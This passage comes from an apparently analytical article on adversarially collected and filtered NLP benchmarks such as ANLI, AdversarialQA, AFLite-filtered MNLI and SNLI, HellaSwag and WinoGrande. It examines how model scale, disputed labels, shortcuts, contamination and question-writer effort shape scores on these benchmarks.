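The two OLMo models give the clearest comparison of scale because they had the same training data. The larger one scored 10.2 points higher on ANLI and half a point higher on MNLI. Neither is related to BERT or RoBERTa, so the ANLI gain cannot come from replacing an adversary with a different kind of model. The larger gain on ANLI fits the prediction that adversarial selection makes the scaling curve steeper above the adversary's level. But a larger gain on MNLI might have been impossible for other reasons, since RoBERTa had already reached 90.8 per cent on it in 2019 and none of these eight models did better.

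The three models that score about 89 per cent on MNLI range from 51 to 75 per cent on ANLI, so an adversarial test from 2019 and 2020 can still distinguish between models that MNLI cannot.

No ANLI scores appear to have been published for the flagship models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in 2025 and 2026. Developers rarely report results on natural language inference tests any more. Grok 4.7's 77.9 per cent is the highest score here, but it comes from only the first 400 questions of each test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result probably understates its ability, because its reasoning was turned off and it strongly favored one answer when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis altered the questions.

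### Premise length and the kinds of inference

Nearly all of ANLI's passages exceed twenty words, compared with 14 per cent of SNLI's premises and fewer than 40 per cent of MNLI's. The extra length could lower every model's score, and it could delay the rise if small models struggle with longer texts. Length cannot explain the differences between rounds 1 and 2, whose passages came from the same source by the same method. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 22 points lower on round 2 than on round 1, while BERT scored 29 points higher.

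The inferences in ANLI are also different. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) had a linguist review all 3,200 questions in ANLI's development set, a second set of verified model errors that researchers use for tuning. The linguist marked what a reader needs to reach the official label, and a question could have several marks.

| What the reader needs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
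|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates or ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Outside facts or a sense of what is plausible | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| Basic inferences such as negation, comparison, cause and effect | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Working out who or what a word refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Wordplay, unusual syntax or unstated implications | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |

One round 2 passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film that is a remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. A reader has to notice that there are two films, know that the year is 2019, and subtract twice. The official label is entailment, but the adversary model predicted contradiction.

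Numbers appear in 30 per cent of ANLI's hypotheses in round 1 and 15 per cent in round 3, but in only 4 per cent of SNLI's and 8 or 9 per cent of MNLI's. This difference affects what models learn. When Nie and colleagues added ANLI to RoBERTa's training data, the model's accuracy on a separate test of numerical inference rose from 62.1 to 80.6 per cent.

GPT-3's results suggest that arithmetic was not what held models back on ANLI. The version with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time, while the largest version almost always got them right. If arithmetic had been the obstacle, this sudden improvement should have raised scores first on the rounds with the most numerical questions. Instead, the largest version's gain came mainly on round 3, which has half as many numerical questions as the earlier rounds. Round 3 was also the hardest round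 for BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet after they had trained on all the data.

Common-sense inference is a more plausible cause. About six in ten questions in every round require outside facts or judgements of plausibility, and larger models generally encode more knowledge. But the linguist did not mark MNLI in the same way, so there is no direct comparison of how often the two tests require such knowledge.

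The content of the questions is also partly tied to selection, because writers would have kept returning to dates if BERT was bad at them. Wikipedia passages prompt such questions too, since most articles give a date in the first line. The shift towards numbers therefore reflects both the adversary and the passages, but these counts don't show how much each contributed.

### Prompt format

A prompted model has to work out what kind of answer is expected, which a model trained on inference questions has already learned. This seems to explain a good part of the flat stretch at chance. Megatron-Turing gained 3.1 points from a single example and nothing from more. Madaan and colleagues found poor results without examples on four of their five inference tests, a large improvement with one example, and little further gain after three or four. Since one example can hardly teach a model to draw inferences,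 the initial gain probably comes from showing it how to answer.

Models had the same difficulty with ordinary tests. On RTE, a two-label entailment test where guessing scores 50 per cent, most of the smaller GPT-3 models stayed near chance, and the largest scored 69 per cent. Madaan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens (word pieces), and it never rose above chance on SNLI or MNLI. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text started to improve on ANLI after 250 billion tokens and passed the trained BERT after 500 billion.

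A flat curve for small prompted models is therefore weak evidence about adversarial collection, since ordinary inference tests can produce one too. Results from models that understand the task are stronger evidence. By 2024 the best models had reached 80 to 90 per cent on some of the other tests but were still at or below 70 on ANLI's round 3. For the instruction-trained models that Perez and colleagues tested, the best set of examples added only 2 to 7 points, much less than the gap between the small and larger models.

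### Disputed labels

In natural language inference, label problems seem more serious in the ordinary test than in the adversarial one, even though adversarial selection should concentrate label errors, as the worked example in the previous section showed. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI questions that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found some room for interpretation in every one. In one, the premise is "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis is "This is how things are and there are no apologies about it." MNLI labels this contradiction, but of a hundred people, 48 called it entailment, 40 contradiction and 12 neutral.

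Those hundred opinions come from ChaosNLI, which collected a hundred labels for each of about 1,500 MNLI questions. Using the majority's choice changes 32 per cent of the official labels for these questions and raises Llama 3.1 405B's score on them from 64.0 to 69.7 per cent. The questions are harder than MNLI as a whole, so the share of doubtful labels in the full test is presumably lower.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also had two language models write new questions following MNLI's instructions, and kept only those on which every human label matched the intended one. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 both scored 98.2 per cent on these, compared with 80.7 and 71.8 on MNLI. The new questions may be easier in other ways, and most had only one human label. Still, such a large difference suggests that many of the remaining MNLI errors are disagreements about labels rather than failures to understand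 the text.

ANLI seems to have fewer bad labels. The linguist in the study by Williams and colleagues disagreed with the official label on 3.3 per cent of the development questions in round 1, 2.5 per cent in round 2 and 2.2 per cent in round 3. Nie and colleagues had earlier checked 500 questions per round and found 3 or 4 per cent ambiguous or debatable. If the test questions are similar, bad labels account for only a small part of the 22 points that Grok 4.7 still lacks. However, ChaosNLI does not cover ANLI, and its hundred readers per question might have disputed more labels than one linguist did.

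Some labels have also gone out of date. The two versions of *Toolbox Murders*, for example, are 48 and 22 years old in 2026, so a model that uses the current year can reasonably give a different answer from the official one.

This suggests a less favorable interpretation of the OLMo result. MNLI scores may have stopped rising near 90 per cent because the dataset's labels don't allow much higher scores, while ANLI's stricter verification left room for further gains. The difference in slope would then come partly from better human checks, which ordinary collection could also have used.

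### Shortcuts

The wording patterns that let the hypothesis-only model score 62 per cent on MNLI could help explain why MNLI scores rise early. A model that associates words such as "never" with contradiction can score well above chance before it can compare two texts reliably.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this by deleting all the nouns from the questions, which often leaves too little for a person to answer them, and measuring how much of each model's above-chance performance remained. Models that answered without reasoning kept 36 to 72 per cent of it on MNLI, compared with 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI. Model size made little difference. On MNLI, the smaller OLMo model kept 68 per cent and the larger one kept 70.

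Adversarial collection removes such shortcuts. BERT had learned the patterns in SNLI and MNLI during training, so it was likely to label a hypothesis correctly when the wording gave away the answer, and only questions it got wrong entered the test. The remaining questions depend more on comparing the passage with the hypothesis, an ability that may develop later. Although this is a selection effect, it does not depend on quirks of one model and should persist after the adversary is obsolete.

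With nouns removed, Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept 43 per cent of its above-chance performance on MNLI and 38 per cent on ANLI. It was also the only model to score higher on the original ANLI questions than on MNLI. This may be peculiar to Grok, since the evidence comes from one model and 400 questions per test, but it is what one would expect if reasoning helps most when the wording offers few clues to the answer.

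### Contamination

Newer models might also do better because they saw ANLI during pretraining. Madaan and colleagues looked for eight-token sequences that appeared in both the test questions and the training text of their own two models. Almost every ANLI question contained at least one, probably because the passages come from public sources. They found no sign that the overlap inflated scores, except under the strictest definition, which left too few clean questions for a reliable comparison.

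Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched for longer, thirteen-word sequences in the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of the OLMo models they tested. They found the passages for 72 per cent of round 1 questions and 71 per cent of round 2 questions, compared with 21 per cent of MNLI's premises. They found only 1 to 4 per cent of the long hypotheses in either test. The models were therefore probably trained on many of the Wikipedia articles behind ANLI, but seldom on the questions themselves. Training on an article may help a model answer a question about it, but the article does not include the label.

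Neither search covers ANLI's roughly 163,000 published training questions. A developer could train a model on them without breaking any rule, and when Nie and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, its scores on the later rounds rose by more than 20 points. For most of the 2026 models, outsiders cannot check whether this happened. The rise from 40 per cent to the seventies may therefore combine greater ability with training on the failures, and outsiders cannot tell from the published scores how much each contributed.

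## Reading comprehension: a randomized comparison of question writers

ANLI differs from MNLI in its passages, pay and label checks as well as in its use of an adversary, so the gap between the two tests has several possible causes. Researchers have separated some of these causes in reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by copying a stretch of text from a passage. One group collected questions against three adversaries under the same rules. Another randomly assigned writers to work with or without an adversary.

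Both groups use two scores. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the official one. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, so a model that answers "New York City" when the official answer is "New York" scores zero on exact match but 80 per cent on F1.

### One task, three adversaries

The ordinary test here is SQuAD, about 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. To build AdversarialQA, Bartolo and colleagues followed SQuAD's procedure but added an adversary, a model that the writers tried to beat. They did this three times, with BiDAF (a 2017 model that predates BERT-style pretraining), BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. All three had trained on SQuAD. Writers beat BiDAF in 59.4 per cent of attempts, BERT in 47.1 and RoBERTa in 44.0.

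Bartolo and colleagues then trained new copies of each model and tested them on 1,000 questions from each collection. The table gives average F1 scores. The human scores come from validators who answered the same questions.

| Reader | SQuAD | Questions that fooled BiDAF | Questions that fooled BERT | Questions that fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, trained on SQuAD | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
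| BERT, trained on SQuAD | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa, trained on SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| RoBERTa, trained on SQuAD and all three new sets | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |
| Human validators | not measured | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

BERT and RoBERTa score almost the same on SQuAD, so they are useful to compare. RoBERTa leads by 7.6 points on the questions that fooled BERT and trails by 2.2 points on those that fooled RoBERTa. With 1,000 test questions, the 2.2-point difference could be due to chance, but the reversal matches the one in ANLI.

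Replacing BiDAF with BERT raises F1 by 16.8 points on SQuAD, 39.2 on the questions that fooled BiDAF and 12.1 on those that fooled RoBERTa. The 12.1-point gain fits the prediction that selection flattens the curve below the adversary's level, but the results on the questions that fooled BERT do not. On those questions, F1 rises by 26.2 points from BiDAF to RoBERTa, compared with 16.2 on SQuAD, even though RoBERTa is no more accurate than BERT on SQuAD. BiDAF differs from the other two models in design and pretraining, so these comparisons reflect more than an increase in scale.

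AdversarialQA also directly measures how much scores rise when the adversary is merely retrained. The three original adversaries had F1 scores of 5 or 6 on the questions that fooled them, because the collection rule excluded questions they answered well. Copies trained on the same data with different random seeds averaged 21.3 for BiDAF, 29.4 for BERT and 26.7 for RoBERTa. (The BERT figure in the table, 35.9, is higher, and Bartolo and colleagues do not explain the difference.) On the questions that fooled BERT, RoBERTa scores 38 F1 points higher than the original adversary, but retraining BERT would have produced 24 of those points without any improvement in the model.

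The questions also became more demanding. In samples of 100 questions, 57 per cent of those from SQuAD used almost the same words as the part of the passage that gave the answer, compared with only 8 per cent of those that fooled BiDAF. With stronger adversaries, more questions required outside knowledge or facts from several sentences. Human scores fell too, which suggests that the later sets contain harder questions, more doubtful answers or both.

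Bartolo and colleagues warned that sets built with weak adversaries could become outdated, and this soon happened. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) tested a version of ELECTRA, another pretrained language model, trained on SQuAD, AdversarialQA and machine-written questions. Its F1 was 77.6 on the questions that fooled BiDAF, 71.5 on those that fooled BERT and 63.2 on those that fooled RoBERTa. The first score, on the set with the weakest adversary, is within a point of the human one, while the last is still 10 points below. On SQuAD's usual scoring, the same model reached 94.5, less than a point above the original RoBERTa adversary, so much of the rise on AdversarialQA came from training on questions that had fooled earlier models.

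### Random assignment

SQuAD and AdversarialQA still had different writers and passages. Kaushik and colleagues removed these differences in a randomized study. One group of workers tried to fool BERT, a second tried to fool ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions without a model to fool.

All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Both adversary models were trained on about 23,100 questions from a version of Natural Questions, and each matched the official answer exactly on 73 to 74 per cent of similar questions. Workers earned 75 cents per passage for writing five questions, or about 15 dollars an hour. Those facing a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong, which could double their pay. The 741 workers wrote more than 150,000 questions, about 50,000 per group.

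A separate group of workers checked about a fifth of the questions. The researchers discarded all of a writer's questions if at least 20 per cent of those checked were faulty. This screening was weaker than ANLI's check of every model error, so some questions that "fooled" BERT may have had a wrong official answer.

### Separating selection from effort

A score on adversarial questions can be low because people tried to write hard questions or because the researchers kept only those that fooled the model. To separate these causes, Kaushik and colleagues first identified the passages on which at least one question had fooled BERT. They then built three test sets of 1,130 questions each, with the same number of questions per passage. The first contained questions that had fooled BERT. The second was drawn at random from all the questions the adversarial group had written about those passages,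 whether or not they fooled BERT. The third was drawn at random from the ordinary group's questions. They built three more sets the same way for ELECTRA, with 1,456 questions each.

RoBERTa is the best model to compare across these sets because it was not an adversary in this study, so the collection rule did not force any of its scores to zero. Several of the published ELECTRA scores on the BERT sets are also identical to BERT's, which looks like a copying error.

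RoBERTa trained on the original data scored 32.7 per cent exact match on the ordinary questions, 28.6 on a random sample from the adversarial group and 7.3 on the questions that had fooled BERT. The writers' effort to fool BERT lowered RoBERTa's score by 4.1 points, and selecting only the questions that succeeded lowered it by another 21.3, which is 84 per cent of the total drop.

The table shows the same calculation for the ELECTRA sets and for versions of RoBERTa also trained on new ordinary questions from the study.

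| Adversary | RoBERTa's training questions | Ordinary questions | Random draw of adversarial questions | Questions that fooled the adversary | Points lost to effort | Points lost to selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original | 32.7 | 28.6 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 21.3 |
| BERT | Original and new ordinary | 75.0 | 67.3 | 41.5 | 7.7 | 25.8 |
| ELECTRA | Original | 64.5 | 59.1 | 49.2 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
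| ELECTRA | Original and new ordinary | 77.6 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 8.6 | 7.5 |

Selection lowers scores more than effort does in three of the four rows, though the difference is much smaller with ELECTRA as the adversary. In the last row, effort lowers scores slightly more. That row probably overstates the effect of effort, because a model trained on ordinary questions has an advantage on the ordinary test set. When RoBERTa was trained on the original data and a random draw of questions written to fool BERT, the gap between its scores on the ordinary and adversarial draws in the BERT sets shrank to 1.9 points.

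The effect of effort is also small relative to the sampling error. For the model trained only on the original data, it is about two standard errors with BERT as the adversary and three with ELECTRA. Kaushik and colleagues' choice of passages may also exaggerate the effect. They included a passage only if one of its adversarial questions had fooled the adversary, which makes model failures more common among the adversarial questions. They set no such condition for the ordinary questions.

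RoBERTa correctly answered only 7.3 per cent of the questions BERT failed, but 49.2 per cent of those ELECTRA failed. The bound derived earlier puts RoBERTa's minimum accuracy on BERT's failures at zero, since the two models are equally accurate on the original data. RoBERTa is also closer to BERT than to ELECTRA in design and pretraining, which may explain why it repeated more of BERT's errors. Its low score on BERT's failures therefore doesn't mean that adversarial questions are this hard for every new model.

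### A larger drop that began with ordinary questions

RoBERTa scored 73.5 per cent on the original development set and 41 points lower on the new ordinary questions, where neither effort nor selection was a factor. That drop is larger than the one from the ordinary questions to those BERT failed. Comparing only the original score with the 7.3 per cent would therefore attribute the full 66-point fall to the adversary, although most of it occurred on the new ordinary questions.

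The most likely explanation for the gap is a change in question style. The original questions came from people searching Google who had not seen the passage, while the study's writers had it in front of them. After RoBERTa was also trained on about 11,300 of the new ordinary questions, it scored 75.0 per cent on the ordinary test set and still scored 73.0 per cent on the original one. Training would probably not have closed the gap so completely if the new questions were just harder or had many wrong answers.

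BERT's errors influenced which passages the ordinary questions were about, and those passages may be harder than average. Passage difficulty cannot easily account for the size of the drop, since Kaushik and colleagues chose the ELECTRA passages in the same way and RoBERTa scored 64.5 per cent on the ordinary questions there. The paper does not explain why the same model did almost twice as well on one ordinary set as on the other. The change of questions may have lowered scores by anything from 9 to 41 points, so the BERT figures should be treated with some caution.

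### How the writers changed their questions

The random draws also show how writers adapted to the model. In the ordinary development set for the BERT passages, 148 of 1,130 questions began with "when". The number fell to 103 in the adversarial draw and to 50 among the questions that fooled BERT. "Who" questions fell from 220 to 182 to 159, while "what" questions rose from 416 to 492 to 587. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that workers saw BERT handle dates and names well and moved on to other subjects.

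Nearly half of the fall in "when" questions therefore occurred before any selection, but RoBERTa lost only 4.1 points at that stage. Writers changed what they asked about much more than they changed how often RoBERTa could answer.

Some successful questions are odd. "What is Lothal and its ancient location?" combines two questions but needs a single answer. Another question is about where the workers of a new stock exchange will come from, but the passage says only that some staff will come from the exchange that owns it. A model's failure on such questions may reveal little about how it would handle ordinary ones.

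### When writers have to work harder

Trying to fool a model can matter even less when the model is strong. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues also randomly assigned workers to ordinary or adversarial writing, using an ELECTRA model trained on AdversarialQA. Three other people checked each question. The model failed on 0.63 per cent of the valid ordinary questions and 1.86 per cent of the valid adversarial ones. Adversarial writing roughly tripled the failure rate, but the model still answered more than 98 per cent of the valid adversarial questions correctly. A test made from all these adversarial questions would have been saturated from the start, while one made only from the failures would have given the same model a score near zero.

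These results come from crowd workers offered a small bonus, and more skilled writers can do much better. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe their attempts to fool a leading model. All three had postgraduate training in linguistics and language processing. Of their 100 questions, 45 counted as successes before outside validation. They could skip passages that looked unpromising, and when working alone they needed about 26 minutes per success. The small effect of effort in the randomized studies may therefore not apply to experts who have time to study a model's weaknesses.

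The three writers also found that the scoring rule missed some errors. In another 10 of their 100 questions, they judged the model's answer wrong, but it shared enough words with theirs to count as correct. Asked what a film producer was working on, the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy" when the right answer was a sequel to that film. Because the rule counts an answer as wrong only if the word overlap is below 40 per cent, it is more likely to catch failures in which the model picks the wrong part of the passage, and it misses many in which the model omits a decisive word. Kaushik and colleagues used the same rule, so their "questions that fooled BERT" include only some of the questions BERT got wrong.

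### Training on the failures

Most of the benefit of training on BERT's failures came from seeing the new style of question. RoBERTa trained only on 11,300 questions that had fooled BERT scored 49.2 per cent on the test set of such questions, compared with 7.3 per cent when trained on the original data. Training on the same number of ordinary questions from the study, written without an adversary, raised the score to 42.9 per cent. Without that comparison, a researcher could easily credit the whole rise to learning from failures.

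Training on questions that BERT had answered wrongly helped more on other adversarial tests. On AdversarialQA, RoBERTa trained on these questions beat RoBERTa trained on ordinary ones by 6 to 10 points of exact match. On 12 datasets from other sources, most of them collected without an adversary, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. BERT did significantly better with them on nine of the 12, and by more than 10 points on six. One exception was DROP, a test of numerical and other reasoning over text, where RoBERTa scored 34.1 per cent after training on the questions BERT got wrong and 24.4 per cent after training on ordinary ones. DROP's writers had also worked against a model, so it may require the same skills.

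Kaushik and colleagues report that a random sample of the adversarial questions usually made better training data than only the questions that fooled the model. Keeping only those questions apparently left out examples that teach a model how to handle the others.

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues got a different result on the same 12 datasets. ELECTRA averaged 58.8 F1 after training on their adversarial questions, compared with 52.0 after training on ordinary ones. Their training sets had only 2,000 questions, all validated, and included questions the adversary had answered correctly. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement. In both studies, training on adversarial questions helped on other adversarial tests.

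### Open models in 2024 and 2026

Larger models had not closed the gap by 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all did substantially worse on adversarial question answering than on ordinary SQuAD. None of them was related to the models that AdversarialQA's question writers had tried to fool.

In 2026, Perez and colleagues tested the same six open models on AdversarialQA as on ANLI. The table gives each model's F1 with its best set of solved examples in the prompt. The scores without examples are less reliable, because the smaller Gemma and Qwen models have identical scores to two decimal places.

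| Models | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B and 27B | 60.0 | 68.5 |
| Qwen 3, 4B and 30B | 59.5 | 67.9 |
| Phi-4-mini and Phi-4 | 58.0 | 66.0 |

The larger model leads by 8 to 9 points in every family. As on ANLI, replacing an adversary cannot explain this lead, but all six models may have trained on AdversarialQA's published questions. The best score is below the human average of 76.4 across the three sets and slightly below the 70.8 that the specially trained ELECTRA averaged in 2021. The strongest models of 2026 are far more capable than any of these six.

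On Natural Questions, the smaller Gemma model reached 66.7, compared with 60.0 on AdversarialQA. The test conditions were too different to attribute this 6.7-point difference to adversarial collection. Perez and colleagues allowed prompts of up to 4,000 tokens for AdversarialQA and 30,000 for Natural Questions, where the model had to search much longer texts. The best prompt contained 41 solved examples for AdversarialQA and one for Natural Questions. They also used only 500 test questions from Natural Questions. The longer texts probably made Natural Questions harder, in which case the difference understates the gap between ordinary and adversarial questions. SQuAD would have been a closer match, because its passages are short and AdversarialQA's writers followed the same procedure, but Perez and colleagues did not include it.

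## Filtering ordinary test sets with eighteen adversary models

Random assignment makes the question writers comparable, but the two groups still write different questions. Filtering avoids this because the filtered test is a subset of the original. Phang and colleagues filtered four ordinary tests with each of eighteen adversary models in turn, then scored all eighteen models on every version.

The tests were MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. The models ranged from a miniature RoBERTa with 45 million parameters to a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeBERTa, a later Microsoft model. On the full MNLI set, the weakest model scored 60.2 per cent and the strongest 90.8, and most scored between 80 and 90.

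### How the filter works on test questions

AFLite normally trains its classifiers on the same set of questions that it filters. Phang and colleagues changed it so that the test questions never affect the classifiers. For MNLI, each round of filtering had three steps:

1. They trained 64 classifiers, each on a random 50,000 of the training questions.
2. All 64 classifiers predicted the answer to every test question. Each also predicted the answers to the training questions outside its own sample.
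3. They removed every test question that at least three quarters of the classifiers (48 of the 64) answered correctly. They applied the same threshold to the training questions, but removed no more than 10,000 at a time.

Because step 3 sets no limit for test questions, most adversaries removed more than half the test in the first round.

This filtering is milder than keeping only the questions an adversary gets wrong. A question can survive even if 47 of the 64 classifiers answer it correctly, so the adversary's own score doesn't have to fall to zero. The models evaluated on the filtered tests were also separate copies, trained on the full training set. Phang and colleagues trained each model three times, ran each filter three times and averaged the results.

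### Stronger adversaries, lower scores

Nearly every model scored lower when the adversary was stronger. No model scored above 45 per cent on MNLI after it was filtered with DeBERTa-v3-Large, the best of the eighteen. With the strongest adversaries, all the models scored between about 35 and 45 per cent on MNLI and SNLI, where random guessing would score about 33. Most models stayed far above chance on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Phang and colleagues suggest that the models had not yet mastered those two tests, so the classifiers could identify fewer easy questions.

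The weakest models were a partial exception. They did slightly better on three of the four tests as the adversary got stronger, possibly because filtering with a weak adversary leaves questions whose answers contradict crude rules of thumb, and other weak models also get these wrong. A strong adversary answers those questions correctly, so the filter removes them.

The 30-point range on the whole of MNLI thus shrank to about 10 points after filtering. This fits the earlier prediction that selection flattens the scaling curve below the adversary's level, since every other model was weaker than DeBERTa-v3-Large. By the same reasoning, the curve should be steeper above a weak adversary's level. We can check this against results from Le Bras and colleagues, who filtered SNLI with three adversaries of increasing strength and retrained three models on what was left. ESIM is an inference model from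 before BERT, and GloVe is an older way of representing words as numbers.

| | Whole SNLI | Filtered with ESIM and GloVe | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM (with ELMo) | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| Individual people | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa leads BERT by 1.3 points on the full test set and by 4.2 on the version filtered with the weakest adversary. Neither model was the adversary there, so the wider gap reflects a steeper curve. The lead grows to 9.6 points when BERT is the adversary, because the filtering then puts BERT specifically at a disadvantage. When RoBERTa is the adversary, the lead is 5.6 points. The smaller training sets do not explain the wider gaps, since RoBERTa leads by only 0.7 points when both models train on a random 92,000 questions.

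BERT and RoBERTa differ in more than scale, but Le Bras and colleagues also filtered ImageNet with the image classifier EfficientNet-B7 and reported results for several sizes of model in each of two families. From the smallest to the largest ResNet, accuracy rises 2.2 points on the whole test and 6.4 on the filtered one. Most of that difference comes from less training data, because the gain was already 5.1 points when the models trained on a random sample of the same size. In the EfficientNet family, the gains are 8.1 points on the whole test, 9.2 with the random sample and 13.3 after filtering. Compared with random sampling, filtering therefore increased the gain from scale in both families, but only slightly for ResNet.

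### Unfair rankings or noisy ones

The ranking of the models also changed from one filter to the next, most of all on MNLI and SNLI with strong adversaries. Phang and colleagues offer two explanations. The filter may be unfair, with each adversary leaving questions that are harder for some models than for others. Or the remaining questions may be so hard that most models are close to guessing, so small random differences decide the ranking.

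A rough calculation supports the second explanation. With eighteen models spread over 10 points, neighbouring models are on average 0.6 points apart. If 2,000 questions remained after filtering, the standard error of a score near 40 per cent would be 1.1 points, so neighbouring models would often swap places by chance. The original order was also somewhat uncertain, since the top seven models were within 1.7 points of each other on all of MNLI.

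Models fell several places when the filter used their own pretrained base, and noise cannot explain this. By chance alone, some models in the middle of the ranking would have risen, but none did. Some of the instability is therefore unfairness, though the experiment does not show how much.

Rankings don't always change this much. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes an attempt to remove superficial cues from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and uses AFLite as a comparison. After AFLite filtering, the models' order stayed close to the original, with rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.98. The filter used numerical representations from a separate text-embedding model, which may have avoided handicapping any one of the language models.

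Phang and colleagues suggest using several different adversaries at once to spread the handicap among them, although this costs more and doesn't resolve disputed labels. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety test, did the opposite with five model families, keeping harmful questions that at least two of them refused. This could have favoured those families, but only two of the five did noticeably better than three models from outside the group, and both were already known for strong safety training. Three comparison models are too few to rule out a modest bias.

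### Why disputed labels lower the ceiling

Filtering also leaves a higher proportion of questions that people disagree about. Each MNLI question has labels from five people, and across the whole test set 88.5 per cent of these labels match the official answer. The figure falls to 81.3 per cent for the questions that remain after filtering with BERT-Base, and to 73.2 per cent after filtering with DeBERTa-v3-Large. For the questions removed in the first round, it is near 91 per cent whichever adversary is used.

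Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. More labels per question help to distinguish these cases. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, built ChaosNLI, the hundred-label set mentioned earlier, from about 3,100 SNLI and MNLI questions on which the original five people had split three to two. In one SNLI question, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five people chose entailment, but 93 of the new 100 chose neutral. On another question, about a person gliding with a parachute, the new labels split 50 to 50.

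Suppose 55 per cent of people would call a question neutral and 45 per cent entailment. If five of them vote on the label, neutral wins only 59 per cent of the time. A model that always gives the more common answer would therefore score 59 per cent on a large set of such questions, and a more capable model would not score higher.

Filtering makes this worse. Classifiers trained on many thousands of labels tend to predict the answer that most people would give. The filter removes a question when the official answer matches that prediction and keeps it when five unrepresentative voters produced the opposite answer. In the extreme case, only the 41 per cent of questions with the less common answer would remain, and the same model would score zero on them.

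The new majority label differed from the official one on 25 per cent of the relabelled SNLI questions, or 3.8 per cent of the whole validation set. Le Bras and colleagues' strictest filter kept about a sixth of SNLI. If all the questions with differing labels survived the filter, they would make up roughly 23 per cent of the filtered test. RoBERTa got 37 per cent of that test wrong, so unrepresentative labels could explain many of its errors but probably not all.

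ChaosNLI also shows how disputed labels can hide progress. The table gives accuracy on its MNLI questions, scored against the original labels and against the new majority labels. For the last row, Nie, Zhou and Bansal asked another 100 people about 200 of the questions, chosen at random, and scored the majority's answers.

| | Original labels | New majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (2019) | 67.4 | 63.5 |
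| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Majority of 100 other people | 66 | 86 |

RoBERTa matches people on the original labels, and a Llama model with over a thousand times as many parameters does slightly worse. On the new labels, Llama scores 6 points higher than RoBERTa, and people score another 16 points higher. This is not a clean comparison of scale, because RoBERTa had trained on MNLI and may have picked up its labelling habits, while Madaan and colleagues only prompted Llama. But the results do show that a curve can look flat because of the labels used for scoring.

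### The smaller test on ANLI

If disputed labels hold down scores on filtered MNLI, strong models should have more room to improve on an adversarial test whose labels people have checked. Phang and colleagues trained the same eighteen models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on each round of ANLI, and the results fit this prediction. On round 1, about half the models scored at chance, and the stronger ones scored well above it. On rounds 2 and 3, most models scored at chance, RoBERTa-large scored well below it, and only the largest DeBERTa models scored above it.

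Those DeBERTa models score within about a point of RoBERTa-large on MNLI, so ANLI separates models that MNLI barely distinguishes. However, part of the gap on ANLI arises because RoBERTa was one of the adversaries used to collect it, which puts RoBERTa at a disadvantage. Only two of the eighteen models had served as ANLI adversaries, and Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from so few.

### HellaSwag, WinoGrande and later models

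Several well-known tests used filtering from the start. For *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) gave models the beginning of a video description or how-to article and four possible endings. They went beyond filtering as defined here by having OpenAI's first GPT model write the wrong endings. They trained BERT-Large to tell real endings from generated ones, replaced the generated ones it spotted easily, and repeated this until its accuracy stopped falling. People then removed generated endings that seemed realistic.

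An earlier version, SWAG, stayed difficult for only months. Its developers had filtered it with weaker models, and BERT scored over 86 per cent, close to the human score of 88. BERT still scored 74.8 per cent when it saw only the endings. When Zellers and colleagues used BERT to filter endings from SWAG's text generator, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75 per cent, so a better adversary could not make up for badly written wrong endings.

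On HellaSwag, BERT-Large scored 47.3 per cent and people scored 95.6. BERT-Large beat every other model tested even though it had been the adversary, probably because it was much stronger than the others.

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite. Each question is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it. In one, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so ___ had less time to get ready for school. Filtering with RoBERTa reduced about 47,000 questions to 12,282. One of the removed questions was about a monkey that loved balls and ignored blocks because it found one of the two exciting. A classifier can answer that by matching the positive words "loved" and "exciting". The best model scored 79.1 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for people.

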